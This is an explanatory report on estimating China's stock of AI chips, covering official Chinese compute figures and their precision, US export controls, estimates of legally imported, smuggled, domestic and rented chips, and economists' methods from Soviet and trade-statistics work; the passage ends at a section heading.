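# Estimating a state's AI compute when declarations are unreliable and data are withheld

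## What an AI compute stock is and why official figures cannot settle it

A state's AI compute stock is the total capacity of the AI chips that its organisations hold at a given date. The stock limits how large an AI model a country can train and how many people it can serve with one, so governments try to estimate each other's stocks. Nobody keeps an international register of the chips, and states, firms and smugglers all have reasons to misstate what they have. Economists faced the same problem decades ago with countries that hid or distorted their output statistics, and they estimated output from physical quantities, trading partners' customs records, electricity use and satellite images of lights at night. Nearly all published attempts to do the same for AI chips concern China, which publishes a national total and is subject to US restrictions on sales of the best chips.

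### What the chips do and what the export controls restrict

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and running it means multiplying large tables of numbers together. An AI chip does thousands of the individual multiplications at once. Makers rate its speed in floating-point operations per second. A teraflop is 10^12 operations per second, a petaflop 10^15 and an exaflop 10^18.

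Training a model means passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters after each batch. For a large model this takes thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips need very fast links because they constantly exchange results. Serving a model, or inference, means running the finished model to answer requests. A small group of chips can handle a request alone, so an operator can spread the work over many sites. According to *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a report by CAICT, a research academy under China's industry ministry, pre-training a large foundation model takes a cluster of ten thousand high-end cards. A centre of around a hundred petaflops is enough for inference, or for training models of up to roughly ten billion parameters. Two countries with equal stocks can therefore differ a good deal in what they can train if one has big clusters and the other's chips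 are scattered.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. It measures chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), the rated speed in trillions of operations per second times the bit length of the numbers processed. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review applications to export chips to China case by case if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under a set limit. Nvidia's H200 meets both conditions. The bureau applies a presumption of denial to anything faster.

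The controls also depend on the buyer's nationality. In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for customers whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, even if the chips go elsewhere. Since November 2026 the rules have also covered rented chips. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. That threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far fewer than a large training cluster contains.

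### Location, ownership, access and use

"China's compute" can mean at least four different totals. Suppose a Chinese company buys 10,000 chips. It installs 4,000 in a data centre abroad and 6,000 in China, where it leaves 2,000 switched off. It also rents 5,000 chips from a foreign cloud provider. China then has 6,000 chips on its territory. Its organisations own 10,000, which is the compute stock, but they have access to 15,000 and use 13,000.

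Which total matters depends on the question. Satellites and inspectors find chips where they are located, but the largest training run that a company could start next month depends on the chips it can access. A company can have access to far more chips than it owns. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a set of estimates from a research group that tracks AI computing, cloud partners own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

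Use is the hardest of the four to measure, and harder than Chinese statistics suggest. China's industry ministry reported that 71.4% of the country's data-centre racks were "utilised" at the end of June 2026. The Beijing Municipal Government, in definitions published in 2022, defined data-centre utilisation as the number of racks in use divided by the total number of racks, so a rack full of idle chips would count as used. CAICT found that actual workloads vary widely between AI computing centres, and singled out those built by local governments and state-owned platforms as having room for improvement.

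### The H100-equivalent

Chips differ in speed by a factor of ten or more, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of compute. The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a common unit for comparing them. A chip's value in H100e is its rated speed divided by that of an H100 at the same number precision. Epoch AI uses 8-bit precision, at which the H100 is rated at 1,979 teraflops. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 teraflops, so each one counts as 1,299 ÷ 1,979 = 0.66 H100e.

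Precision is the number of bits that the chip spends on each number. Fewer bits mean cruder numbers and faster arithmetic. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 990 teraflops with 16-bit numbers and at 67 with ordinary 32-bit ones, so nobody can interpret a total in exaflops without knowing the precision. China reported 788 exaflops for June 2025, at 16 bits:

788 × 10^18 ÷ (990 × 10^12) ≈ 796,000, or about 800,000 H100e.

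In April 2026 the ministry reported 1,882 exaflops, but the first accounts did not state the numerical precision. The figure equals 0.95 million H100e at 8 bits, 1.9 million at 16 bits and 28 million at 32 bits. The 32-bit reading can be ruled out without Chinese documents, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all the AI chips sold or delivered worldwide at a little over 15 million H100e.

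The H100e unit is based on theoretical peak speed, which real workloads do not reach, and it ignores memory and networking. Nvidia's H20, a chip slowed down to fit an earlier version of the export rules, is rated at 148 teraflops at 16 bits, or 0.15 H100e. But its memory delivers data faster than the H100's, so it serves models much better than 0.15 suggests. At 32 bits, it would count as 0.66 H100e (44 teraflops against the H100's 67). Nvidia also advertises "sparse" speeds, which are twice the ordinary ones but apply only when half of one set of numbers in the calculation are zeros. If Chinese data centres reported sparse speeds for all their chips, the 16-bit totals would represent half as many H100e. The official announcements do not indicate which speeds were reported.

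### What China has published

The figures come mostly from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which calls the quantity "intelligent computing power". A vice-minister announced the 788 exaflops at a conference in August 2025, but the report in Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) does not state the numerical precision. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, labels the same number FP16, meaning 16-bit. Xinhua (2026) later reported 2,185 exaflops at FP16 for the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year. That growth rate matches a starting value of 788 exaflops, which suggests that the earlier figure was also FP16.

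Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) doesn't state the precision of the total or which machines it counts. About a week later, CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's foreign-language arm, gave 1.88 million petaflops at FP16 for the same date. The end-2025 figure appears, again without a precision, in the ministry's 2026–2030 plan for the information and communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), which also sets a target of 9,800 exaflops for 2030.

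| Date | Exaflops | Announced by | Precision | H100e if 16-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End 2024 | 90 | MIIT | Not given, probably 32-bit | Not comparable |
| June 2025 | 788 | MIIT | 16-bit | 0.80 million |
| End 2025 | 1,590 | MIIT | Not given | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | MIIT | 16-bit | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | MIIT | 16-bit | 2.21 million |
| June 2026 | 2,400 | National Institute of Data Development | Not given | 2.42 million |

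Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million), about as much as China declared for the whole country.

The first row of the table is not comparable with the others, and treating them as one series would greatly overstate growth. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) cites the ministry for 90 exaflops of intelligent computing power at the end of 2024, and a national stock does not grow nearly ninefold in six months. The likeliest explanation is that the ministry switched from 32-bit to 16-bit counting. The Beijing definitions of 2022 express a data centre's computing power at 32 bits. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* set a 2025 target of just over 300 exaflops, 35% of it intelligent, or about 105, which makes sense only at 32 bits. A report by the market-research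 firm IDC and the server maker Inspur, as summarised by the journalist Gu, put intelligent computing power in 2024 at 725 exaflops, eight times the ministry's figure for the same year. The ratio between 16-bit and 32-bit speed is about three on an H20 and fifteen on an H100, so a factor of eight is plausible for a mix of chips.

The ministry's later figures imply that China added about 800 exaflops in the second half of 2025 and about 600 in the first half of 2026. IDC and Inspur had expected a total of 1,037 exaflops at the end of 2025. Deliveries may have surged and then slowed, or the ministry may have begun counting data centres it had missed before. These explanations cannot be separated using the published figures. Official bodies also disagree. According to the Internet Info Agency (2026), the director of the National Institute of Data Development gave 2.4 million petaflops (2,400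 exaflops) for the end of June 2026 and called this a rise of 50.9% since the end of 2025. Working backwards gives 1,590 exaflops for December, which matches the ministry's figure, but the two bodies' June figures differ by about 217,000 H100e.

The totals are precise, but it is less clear which machines they include. The Beijing definitions describe an intelligent computing centre as one with servers built around graphics processors and similar accelerators. They put rendering, signal processing and physical simulation in the same class of computing as AI, so some of the counted chips may never run an AI model. An older official index for 2020, in a white paper translated by CSET, a centre at Georgetown University, left out Hong Kong and Macau, whereas US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. CCTV News' *MIIT Unveils Latest Developments in Computing Power* (2026) reports that 52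 facilities have more than 10,000 accelerator cards each. That puts at least 520,000 cards in clusters of the size that CAICT considers necessary for pre-training, but nobody can convert them into H100e without knowing the card models.

The ministry's total also depends on how it collects the data. CGTN reported that a national monitoring platform had connected 1.37 million petaflops by March 2026, about 72% of the total. The ministry must have got the remaining 510 exaflops, or roughly half a million H100e, from some other source, which could be anything from audited returns to a provincial official's estimate.

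### False figures and missing figures

A state can publish a number that it knows to be wrong, or it can withhold data, either by publishing nothing or by leaving out the details that would make the number useful. An outsider can test a false total against chip sales, buildings or electricity, but has nothing to test if the state publishes no figure. A missing total does not necessarily mean the state is hiding something. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports that the United States publishes no national total for AI computing because private companies own most of the machines and measure them by different standards.

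China stopped submitting its most advanced machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, amid rising tensions and US export controls, the ranking's co-founder Jack Dongarra told the South China Morning Post in 2023. The headline ratio of 6,000 compares the ministry's 1,882 exaflops with the Chinese entries on that list. This is a poor measure of what China hides, because the ranking records the 64-bit benchmark speed of machines whose owners choose to enter them, while the ministry adds up 16-bit capacity across the country. The Star itself puts the 1,882 exaflops at only 120 to 230 by the ranking's standard.

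The ministry's recent totals are believable in size. At the end of 2025 they come to about a tenth of the world's chips on Epoch AI's count, somewhat below the 15% share that Tao cites from the same group. But the ministry does not publish which chips make up the stock, so its total cannot show whether China can manage without Nvidia. A stock of 2.2 million H100e would suggest that it can if most of the chips were Huawei's, and that it cannot if most were smuggled Nvidia chips.

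### Who gains from a wrong number

Most of the parties benefit from giving a high number to one audience and a low number to another, so an estimator cannot correct for dishonesty by adjusting every Chinese figure up or down by a fixed percentage.

China's central government has a target of six times the 2025 capacity by 2030, and the ministry that wrote the target also publishes the count. The government benefits from reporting a large total to investors, or to foreign governments that might doubt its technology. It would want to report a small total to an inspector enforcing a limit on chips, and to play down its foreign chips whenever a large count might prompt tighter controls.

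Local governments mostly have reason to boast about their computing power. The Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (June 2026) advertised the province's second place on a national index. Lian (2026), writing in the statistics bureau's newspaper, credits Hohhot with 125 exaflops and first place on a "green computing" index, and describes a budget of 128 million yuan a year to promote the industry. Beijing encourages building ahead of demand, and Tao reports subsidies and other incentives for it. But Tao also reports that any data centre with government support must now use only domestic chips, and that some provinces cut electricity bills by up to half for large facilities that comply. The operator of a subsidised centre full of Nvidia cards therefore has reason to overstate its capacity and to hide which chips it uses.

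AI developers have similar incentives. A Chinese developer that rents chips abroad gains from appearing to stay under the 12 million TPP threshold, and so does the company it rents from. The threshold applies to the combined total of "linked" data centres, and Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the compute that serves Chinese customers. That planning is lawful, but it shows how a rule can change what firms declare even if they keep running the same compute.

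American developers want to attract investors. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI put its rival Anthropic's data-centre capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and its own at 1.9. Epoch AI treats the Anthropic figure as potentially biased and allows extra room for error. OpenAI had a motive to understate its rival's capacity, but spending figures make 1.4 gigawatts look high, if anything. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year, while the memo put its capacity at about 75% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap, but the comparison still shows the risk of inferring the direction of an error from motive alone.

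Chip vendors that want to sell more to China have a newer incentive to report high US shipments, because the Bureau of Industry and Security caps licensed shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half the number shipped to US customers. The bureau says it will check the figures. A vendor opposed to export controls also benefits if Chinese rivals look strong, and during an investigation it benefits if few of its own chips seem to have been diverted. Smugglers hide their shipments from customs, but a broker may well exaggerate his supply to a buyer. The evidence on such motives is thin. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) covers a Singapore data-centre company that US investigators suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China, but the account relies mostly on unnamed officials and there are no public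 charges.

Analysts also have a stake in the estimates. A supporter of export controls can cite a small Chinese stock as proof that the controls work, or a large smuggled one as grounds for stricter enforcement. An opponent can cite a large domestic stock as proof that the controls have failed. Both can often make their case without inventing figures, by choosing a definition that suits it. Tao, for example, compares a fivefold American lead in total AI compute, from Epoch AI's figures, with a lead of up to tenfold in high-performance clusters, from the think tank RAND.

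## Adding up the ways a state obtains chips

An outsider who distrusts a national total can make a separate estimate by adding up its parts. For AI chips, the parts are those that a state's firms import legally, smuggle in, make at home, or rent abroad. Economists used this method for the Soviet Union and still use it for North Korea, and their mistakes are a fair guide to where a chip count will go wrong.

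### Soviet and North Korean output

Western economists did not believe the growth figures that the Soviet Union published, partly because factories could relabel an old product, charge more for it and report the price rise as extra output. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) therefore made its own estimates. Its analysts started from the physical quantities in Soviet yearbooks, such as tonnes of steel and numbers of tractors, which planners needed to be roughly right. To get the growth of one branch of industry, they valued every year's quantities at the same base-year prices:

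growth index = Σ(base-year price × this year's quantity) ÷ Σ(base-year price × base-year quantity)

The analysts then averaged the branches, weighting each by its share of national output. The Soviet state set prices without much regard to cost, so the analysts followed the economist Abram Bergson in removing sales taxes, adding back subsidies and charging for the use of capital. For defence, they used what they called a building-block method, counting the tanks and ships and multiplying each count by an estimated unit cost.

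Western estimates of Soviet growth held up fairly well. Official statistics showed national income rising about ninetyfold between 1928 and 1985, or 8.2% a year. In 1987 the economist Grigorii Khanin and the journalist Vasilii Selyunin calculated in the Moscow magazine *Novy Mir* that it had risen six- or sevenfold, about 3.3% a year. Western estimates, including the CIA's for the years after 1950, fell between the two but much nearer to Khanin's. Angus Maddison, a historian of economic growth, reviewed the CIA's work in *Measuring the Performance of a Communist Command Economy* (1998) and largely accepted its growth rates.

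The CIA did worse on the size of the economy. In the 1980s it put Soviet output at a little over half of American output, while critics such as the economist Anders Åslund argued that it was nearer a third. Much of the dispute was over how far to mark down Soviet goods, such as fridges and flats, for being worse than American ones. The critics thought the analysts had marked them down too little. The yearbooks also left out illegal private trade.

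Prices caused the most embarrassing revision. In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending from 6–8% of output to 11–13% because it had learned that weapons cost far more roubles than it had assumed, not because it had found twice as many weapons.

North Korea publishes so little that the Bank of Korea, the South's central bank, has estimated its GDP every year since 1991. South Korean agencies, including the intelligence service, supply estimates of physical production. The bank multiplies these by South Korean prices and value-added ratios, which are the share of a product's price left after the producer has paid for materials and fuel. If a southern factory keeps 40% and a northern one wastes so much coal that it keeps 20%, using the southern ratio doubles the northern factory's estimated contribution to GDP. The bank warns against comparing its result with other countries'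 GDP. It also has trouble measuring the informal markets on which many North Korean households depend. Critics with inside knowledge eventually challenged the Soviet estimates, but nobody outside North Korea has been able to check the Bank of Korea's.

### The equation for chips

The equivalent for chips is a running account:

S(t) = S(t−1) − R(t) + L(t) + M(t) + D(t)

S(t) is the compute stock at the end of year t, and R(t) is the compute that owners retired or lost to failures during the year. L(t) is legal imports, M(t) is smuggled imports, and D(t) is domestic production that stayed in the country. Every term is in H100e. Rented foreign capacity, F(t), is counted separately because Chinese organisations do not own those chips. S(t) + F(t) is roughly the compute those organisations can access.

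Economists call this the perpetual inventory method and use it to estimate stocks of machinery. Its drawback is that errors carry over from year to year. If an estimator misses 50,000 smuggled chips in 2024, the total remains 50,000 too low every year until those chips wear out.

H100e weights combine different chips into one total, as prices did in the CIA's estimates, and the total likewise depends on the weights chosen. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Chinese firms bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20. At 0.15 H100e each, these add only 224,000 H100e. But ChinaTalk thinks the H20 is arguably better than an H100 for serving models, so an estimator who cared only about that use might count each as a full H100e. Legal imports of the same chips would then total 1.7 million H100e instead of 0.46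 million.

### ChinaTalk's count

ChinaTalk went through the channels one by one and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The last column shows the running total of the medians.

| Channel | Median, H100e | 90% interval | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 0.46 million |
| Smuggled imports | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | 0.91 million |
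| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 1.82 million |
| Foreign capacity used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 2.85 million |

The compute stock, defined by ownership, is therefore about 1.8 million H100e. China's industry ministry declared the equivalent of 1.61 million for the end of 2025. The two figures are close, but little can be concluded from that because nobody knows how many smuggled chips the ministry's count includes.

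Legal imports are the most reliable part of the estimate. They are almost entirely Nvidia chips: 198,000 A100s bought before the controls of October 2022, then the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips, and after October 2023 the H20. The rest are a few tens of thousands of AMD chips. ChinaTalk took most of the numbers from Epoch AI and is least sure about the A100s, because Nvidia sold the same model everywhere. The later models went almost only to Chinese buyers, so the sale of an H20 is evidence that the chip went to China.

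For smuggling in 2024, ChinaTalk used a median estimate of 140,000 chips from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and counted each chip as one H100e. For 2025, it ran a Monte Carlo simulation 200,000 times, each time drawing every uncertain input at random from a plausible range and calculating the total. The median was 312,000 H100e. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher total of 660,000 through 2025.

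Huawei accounts for 701,000 of the 904,000 H100e made domestically, and nine smaller companies account for nearly all the rest. These figures are based on rated speeds, and ChinaTalk admits that no outsider has properly tested whether the chips reach them. This is the same quality problem the CIA faced, and the interval does not fully account for it. Shipment figures for some of the smaller makers stop in mid-2025, so the line combines figures from different dates.

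ChinaTalk calls the remote line "the mother of all uncertainties". It assigned a range to each known cluster abroad, added ranges for American, European and other Asian data centres, and applied a multiplier for undiscovered arrangements. Chinese companies built some of the known clusters. If they also own the chips inside, those chips belong in the stock instead, which would then be larger than 1.8 million.

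ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out. This probably matters little so far. Removing all the A100s and A800s, the oldest chips in its estimate, would lower the owned total by about 100,000 H100e, or under 6%. The omission will matter more later, because Epoch AI expects AI chips to last three to six years and China bought most of its chips after 2023.

ChinaTalk's published interval is too wide if the four estimates are independent. It almost exactly matches the sums of the four low ends in the table (1.75 million) and the four high ends (4.8 million). Independent estimates are unlikely to all be far too low at once, so adding the ends of four 90% intervals gives a range wider than a 90% interval for the sum. A rough correction is to square the distance from each median to its low end, add the squares and take the square root, then do the same for the high ends. That gives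 about 2.2 to 4 million. The wider range would be right only if all the errors moved together, and some could well move in opposite directions, because a firm that can rent good chips in Malaysia has less need for smuggled ones.

In a companion piece for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two writers did not share their numbers until both had finished. Corvino describes this demand-side method as the less precise of the two and says that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel. Either figure could easily be off by a third, so agreement to within a few per cent is mostly luck, though it is evidence against a true total of, say, 10 million.

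### Why Epoch AI's share is so much smaller

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies had just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to more than an eighth. Both use a world total of about 20 million H100e, and they mostly agree on the chips they both count.

Epoch AI's 5% covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei that Chinese customers bought openly. In ChinaTalk's figures, legal imports plus Huawei come to 1.16 million H100e, or 5.8% of the world total. Adding the smaller Chinese chipmakers raises that to 6.8%, then smuggled chips raise it to 9.1% and remote capacity to 14%. Anyone quoting a Chinese share has to say which of these it includes. Including remote capacity also changes the figure from a share of chips owned to a share of chips used. An American cloud company can own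 a chip that a Chinese company uses, so a table that gives America's share by owner and China's by user counts some chips twice.

Epoch AI arrives at its figures from the sellers' accounts. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing hardware every quarter. Epoch AI splits this between chip models, using what executives told investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. The H20 makes a good example. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth in the spring of 2025, and Epoch AI uses a price between $10,000 and $13,000 for that year, with a middle value of about $11,400:

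$4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 ≈ 404,000 chips

404,000 × 0.15 ≈ 61,000 H100e

At $10,000 per chip the estimate would be 460,000 chips, and at $13,000 it would be 354,000, so the price alone moves the count by about 13% either way. Epoch AI's model can be checked against totals given by Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. He put shipments outside China up to October 2025 at 4 million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of its successor, Blackwell. The model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The 15% error on Blackwell is reasonable for a method that uses only financial data, and it is far smaller than the uncertainty about smuggling.

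The second step is to assign the chips to owners. Epoch AI infers the China category by counting chip models designed around the export rules as Chinese-owned and assuming that Huawei sells mainly in China. It puts smuggled chips in a separate category, hidden by default on its website, and assigns rented chips to the cloud company. It does not estimate where the chips are located. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers, so a chip can enter the figures weeks or months before anyone switches it on.

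Nvidia's sales figures already include smuggled chips, recorded under their first buyer. Anyone who adds 450,000 smuggled chips to China's total therefore has to subtract 450,000 from other owners' totals, or the world total will exceed the number manufactured. The method also omits gaming cards, which some people use for AI, and the L40, a cheaper data-centre chip whose sales Epoch AI rounds down to zero. A ministry that counts machines in buildings might well include both.

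### What the H200 licences delivered in 2026

ChinaTalk left out the H200 because the orders were still pending. The chip has the same rated speed as an H100, so each one adds one H100e, more than six times as much as an H20. Large deliveries would have raised the Chinese total quickly.

The researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that in 2026 China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips (90% interval 150,000 to 600,000), with about 60% of that compute coming from legally imported H200s. A B300 is worth roughly 2.5 H100e, so the forecast amounts to around 800,000 H100e in total, including some 480,000 H200s.

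The United States cleared ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia AI chips, according to a Reuters report carried in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Sources differ on the limit for each company. King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) gives 75,000 chips, while James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) gives 100,000, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Together, the ten companies could have bought 750,000 chips under the first limit or a million under the second.

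Hardly any H200s reached China in the first half of the year. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). His statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By 19 August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026).

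On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and that it was no longer shipping any. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) gives the same figure. Using Epoch AI's method and its 2025 price of $22,000 to $30,000 per Hopper chip, that revenue converts to between 80,000 and 109,000 chips, with a middle value of 94,000. The 2026 price in China may have been different, and some of the money may have paid for other server parts. Still, the estimate is consistent with reports of about 10,000 chips each for several large firms. It would match closely if all ten approved companies got that many, but nobody has reported that they did.

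Legal H200 deliveries came to about a fifth of what Grunewald expected, mainly because Beijing restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. The year's total may still fall within his interval, which starts at about 375,000 H100e. If the other channels delivered the 320,000 H100e he expected, the total would be a little over 400,000. An estimator who had counted licences as deliveries would have overestimated legal H200 deliveries by a factor of eight or more.

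AsiaOne repeats an earlier Reuters story that is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. It says around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. At Epoch AI's prices those chips would cost $13 billion to $18 billion, but reported sales to China were $2.4 billion. If Kessler's testimony was right, the chips also cannot have arrived before mid-July. Nvidia may still own them, or it may have booked them as sales to a distributor elsewhere, since the $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue it reported for the quarter was large enough to include them. The 600,000 figure may also be wrong.

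Whether these chips count toward China's compute stock depends on who owns them. If Chinese companies have already paid for them, the chips count wherever they are, and they raise the stock by about a third over ChinaTalk's figure. If they belong to Nvidia, the stock does not change. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, while Beijing's import approvals apply at the mainland border, so an American official and a Chinese official could both describe the same warehouse truthfully and give counts that differ by 600,000 chips.

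### Rented chips leave no customs record

Suppose a Malaysian company imports 10,000 Nvidia chips and installs them near Johor. The customs form correctly gives Malaysia as the destination. A Chinese company then rents the chips, sending its data and receiving a trained model over the internet. No chip crosses the Chinese border. The only traces are a contract, payments and the Malaysian company's records, and outsiders rarely see these. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say.

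The press reports some deals. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion agreement that gave Tencent access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s (about 37,000 H100e) through a Japanese provider. It also reports that Chinese customers reserve capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years at a time. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, describes a larger deal, for about 90,000 H100e. But Aolani, the cloud company in that deal, had not yet bought the chips and was running only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time. A count of announced deals can therefore far exceed the number of chips in service.

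Contract values are also a poor substitute for chip counts. A contract value of $2.5 billion for 36,000 chips works out to about $69,000 per chip, nearly twice what Epoch AI estimates Nvidia earns on a B200, presumably because the total includes complete servers and another company's profit. Dividing the $2.5 billion by Nvidia's price would have given about 67,000 chips. This method works for Nvidia's own revenue but can be badly wrong when applied to other companies' sales.

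King tried to set upper and lower bounds on the total. For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide between 2022 and the end of 2025. King then excluded Chinese buyers and companies that don't run clouds, which left about 16 million, and subtracted what the leading American AI developers use, which left 11 million. Further deductions reduced the figure to 9 million. The lower bound, 670,000, is the sum of rentals reported by journalists or disclosed in company statements.

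The upper bound is not much help, because China would reach it only by renting every available chip in the world. King thinks the truth is probably near the bottom of the range, if the press reports are accurate. ChinaTalk's estimate of one million is a little higher, as expected, because it allows for undiscovered deals. But it relies on much the same kind of evidence, so it doesn't independently confirm King's figure.

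The percentage by which renting increases China's capacity depends on which chips are counted in the baseline. King calculates that ChinaTalk's figure of one million rented chips would raise Chinese access to compute by at least 80%. The increase is 56% when measured against ChinaTalk's own figure for owned chips, but leaving smuggled chips out of that figure removes most of the difference.

Chinese companies can probably use this capacity for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data to and from China, but the heaviest data traffic during training is between chips in the same building, so the distance to Beijing hardly matters. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have been training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle, but they would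 limit only some kinds of work.

These estimates all predate the US licensing rule of November 2026 for rented chips. The ByteDance cluster in Malaysia would be roughly 120 times the rule's threshold of about 760 H100e. The rule could substantially reduce new rentals. Its effect on chips already installed is less clear, because an export triggers the rule and some existing contracts will run into the 2030s.

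The rule could also create the record that is missing now, because licence applicants would presumably have to name the tenant and state the amount of compute, although the Bureau of Industry and Security might not publish either. Companies could avoid applying by keeping each site below the threshold, but spreading ChinaTalk's million H100e that way would take about 1,350 separate data centres with no links between them. That would rule out large training runs, so an operator who wanted one would have more reason to hide the customer's identity.

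## Comparing the customs records of both trading partners

A smuggled chip, unlike a rented one, has to cross the Chinese border. It usually passes through at least two customs offices, one in the country it leaves and one in the country it enters. Economists call the two countries' records of the same trade "mirror statistics". If a smuggler lies at only one border, the records disagree, and the size of the discrepancy is a rough measure of how much he hid.

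### Matching the two records

The two partners' totals rarely match even when everyone reports honestly, so an analyst has to remove the differences with innocent causes before drawing conclusions from the rest.

The analyst first has to match the products in the two countries' records. Almost every country classifies goods under the Harmonized System, in which the first six digits of a product code mean the same thing everywhere. Countries can add their own digits after those, so the comparison works only at six digits or fewer. If traders could plausibly file the same product under two codes, the analyst adds together the trade recorded under both codes in each country's records.

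The recorded values also differ, because exporters normally declare what the goods are worth at the point of departure, while most importing countries add freight and insurance. The International Monetary Fund long assumed that this raised the import figure by 10%, but now assumes 6%. Goods that leave in December and arrive in January are recorded in different years. Re-exports cause the most trouble. If a factory in country A sells to a dealer in Singapore who resells to China, A records an export to Singapore, while China, which lists its imports by country of origin, records an import from A.

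Suppose China records $105 million of imports from A, and A records $60 million of exports to China. The raw gap is $45 million. If freight and insurance add 5%, the Chinese figure comes to $100 million at A's prices. Of that, $6 million left A the previous December and $14 million went through Singapore. The analyst takes off both:

105 ÷ 1.05 − 6 − 14 − 60 = $20 million

More than half of the raw gap had an innocent explanation, and the remaining $20 million may have one too. The economist Oskar Morgenstern compared several countries' records of the gold they shipped to each other before the First World War and found that they disagreed badly, even though gold is easy to identify and value.

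### Importers who dodge a tax

The economist Jagdish Bhagwati used this comparison to test for fraud in a 1964 article, *On the Underinvoicing of Imports*. An importer who faced a high tariff could save money by declaring a low value, but the foreign seller had no reason to give his own customs office the same false figure. Bhagwati compared Turkey's import records with its trading partners' export records. For a number of products, the partners' figures were higher, although freight and insurance would normally make the import figures higher.

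Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei made the test much sharper in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004). They took Hong Kong's reported exports to mainland China and China's reported imports from Hong Kong in 1998, matched them at six digits, and calculated for each product

gap = ln(exports reported by Hong Kong) − ln(imports reported by China)

They then compared the gap with the tax on each product (tariff plus value-added tax). Each extra percentage point of tax went with a gap about 3% larger, so a product taxed ten points more than another would have a gap about a third larger. The gap also tended to be larger where closely related products carried a lower tax. Some importers were evidently declaring goods as similar products with lower taxes, as well as understating values.

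The link between the gap and the tax rate is better evidence than the gap itself. Much of what Hong Kong sends to the mainland comes from somewhere else, and an importer may name either Hong Kong or the country of manufacture, so the average gap could be badly wrong. But honest confusion has no obvious reason to be worse for highly taxed goods, so measuring how the gap changes with the incentive to cheat can work even when much of the data is bad. This has limits, because Fisman, Wei and Peter Moustakerski later found that traders sent a larger share of highly taxed goods through Hong Kong, although the detour gave them no legal tax advantage.

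### Russia without Russian statistics

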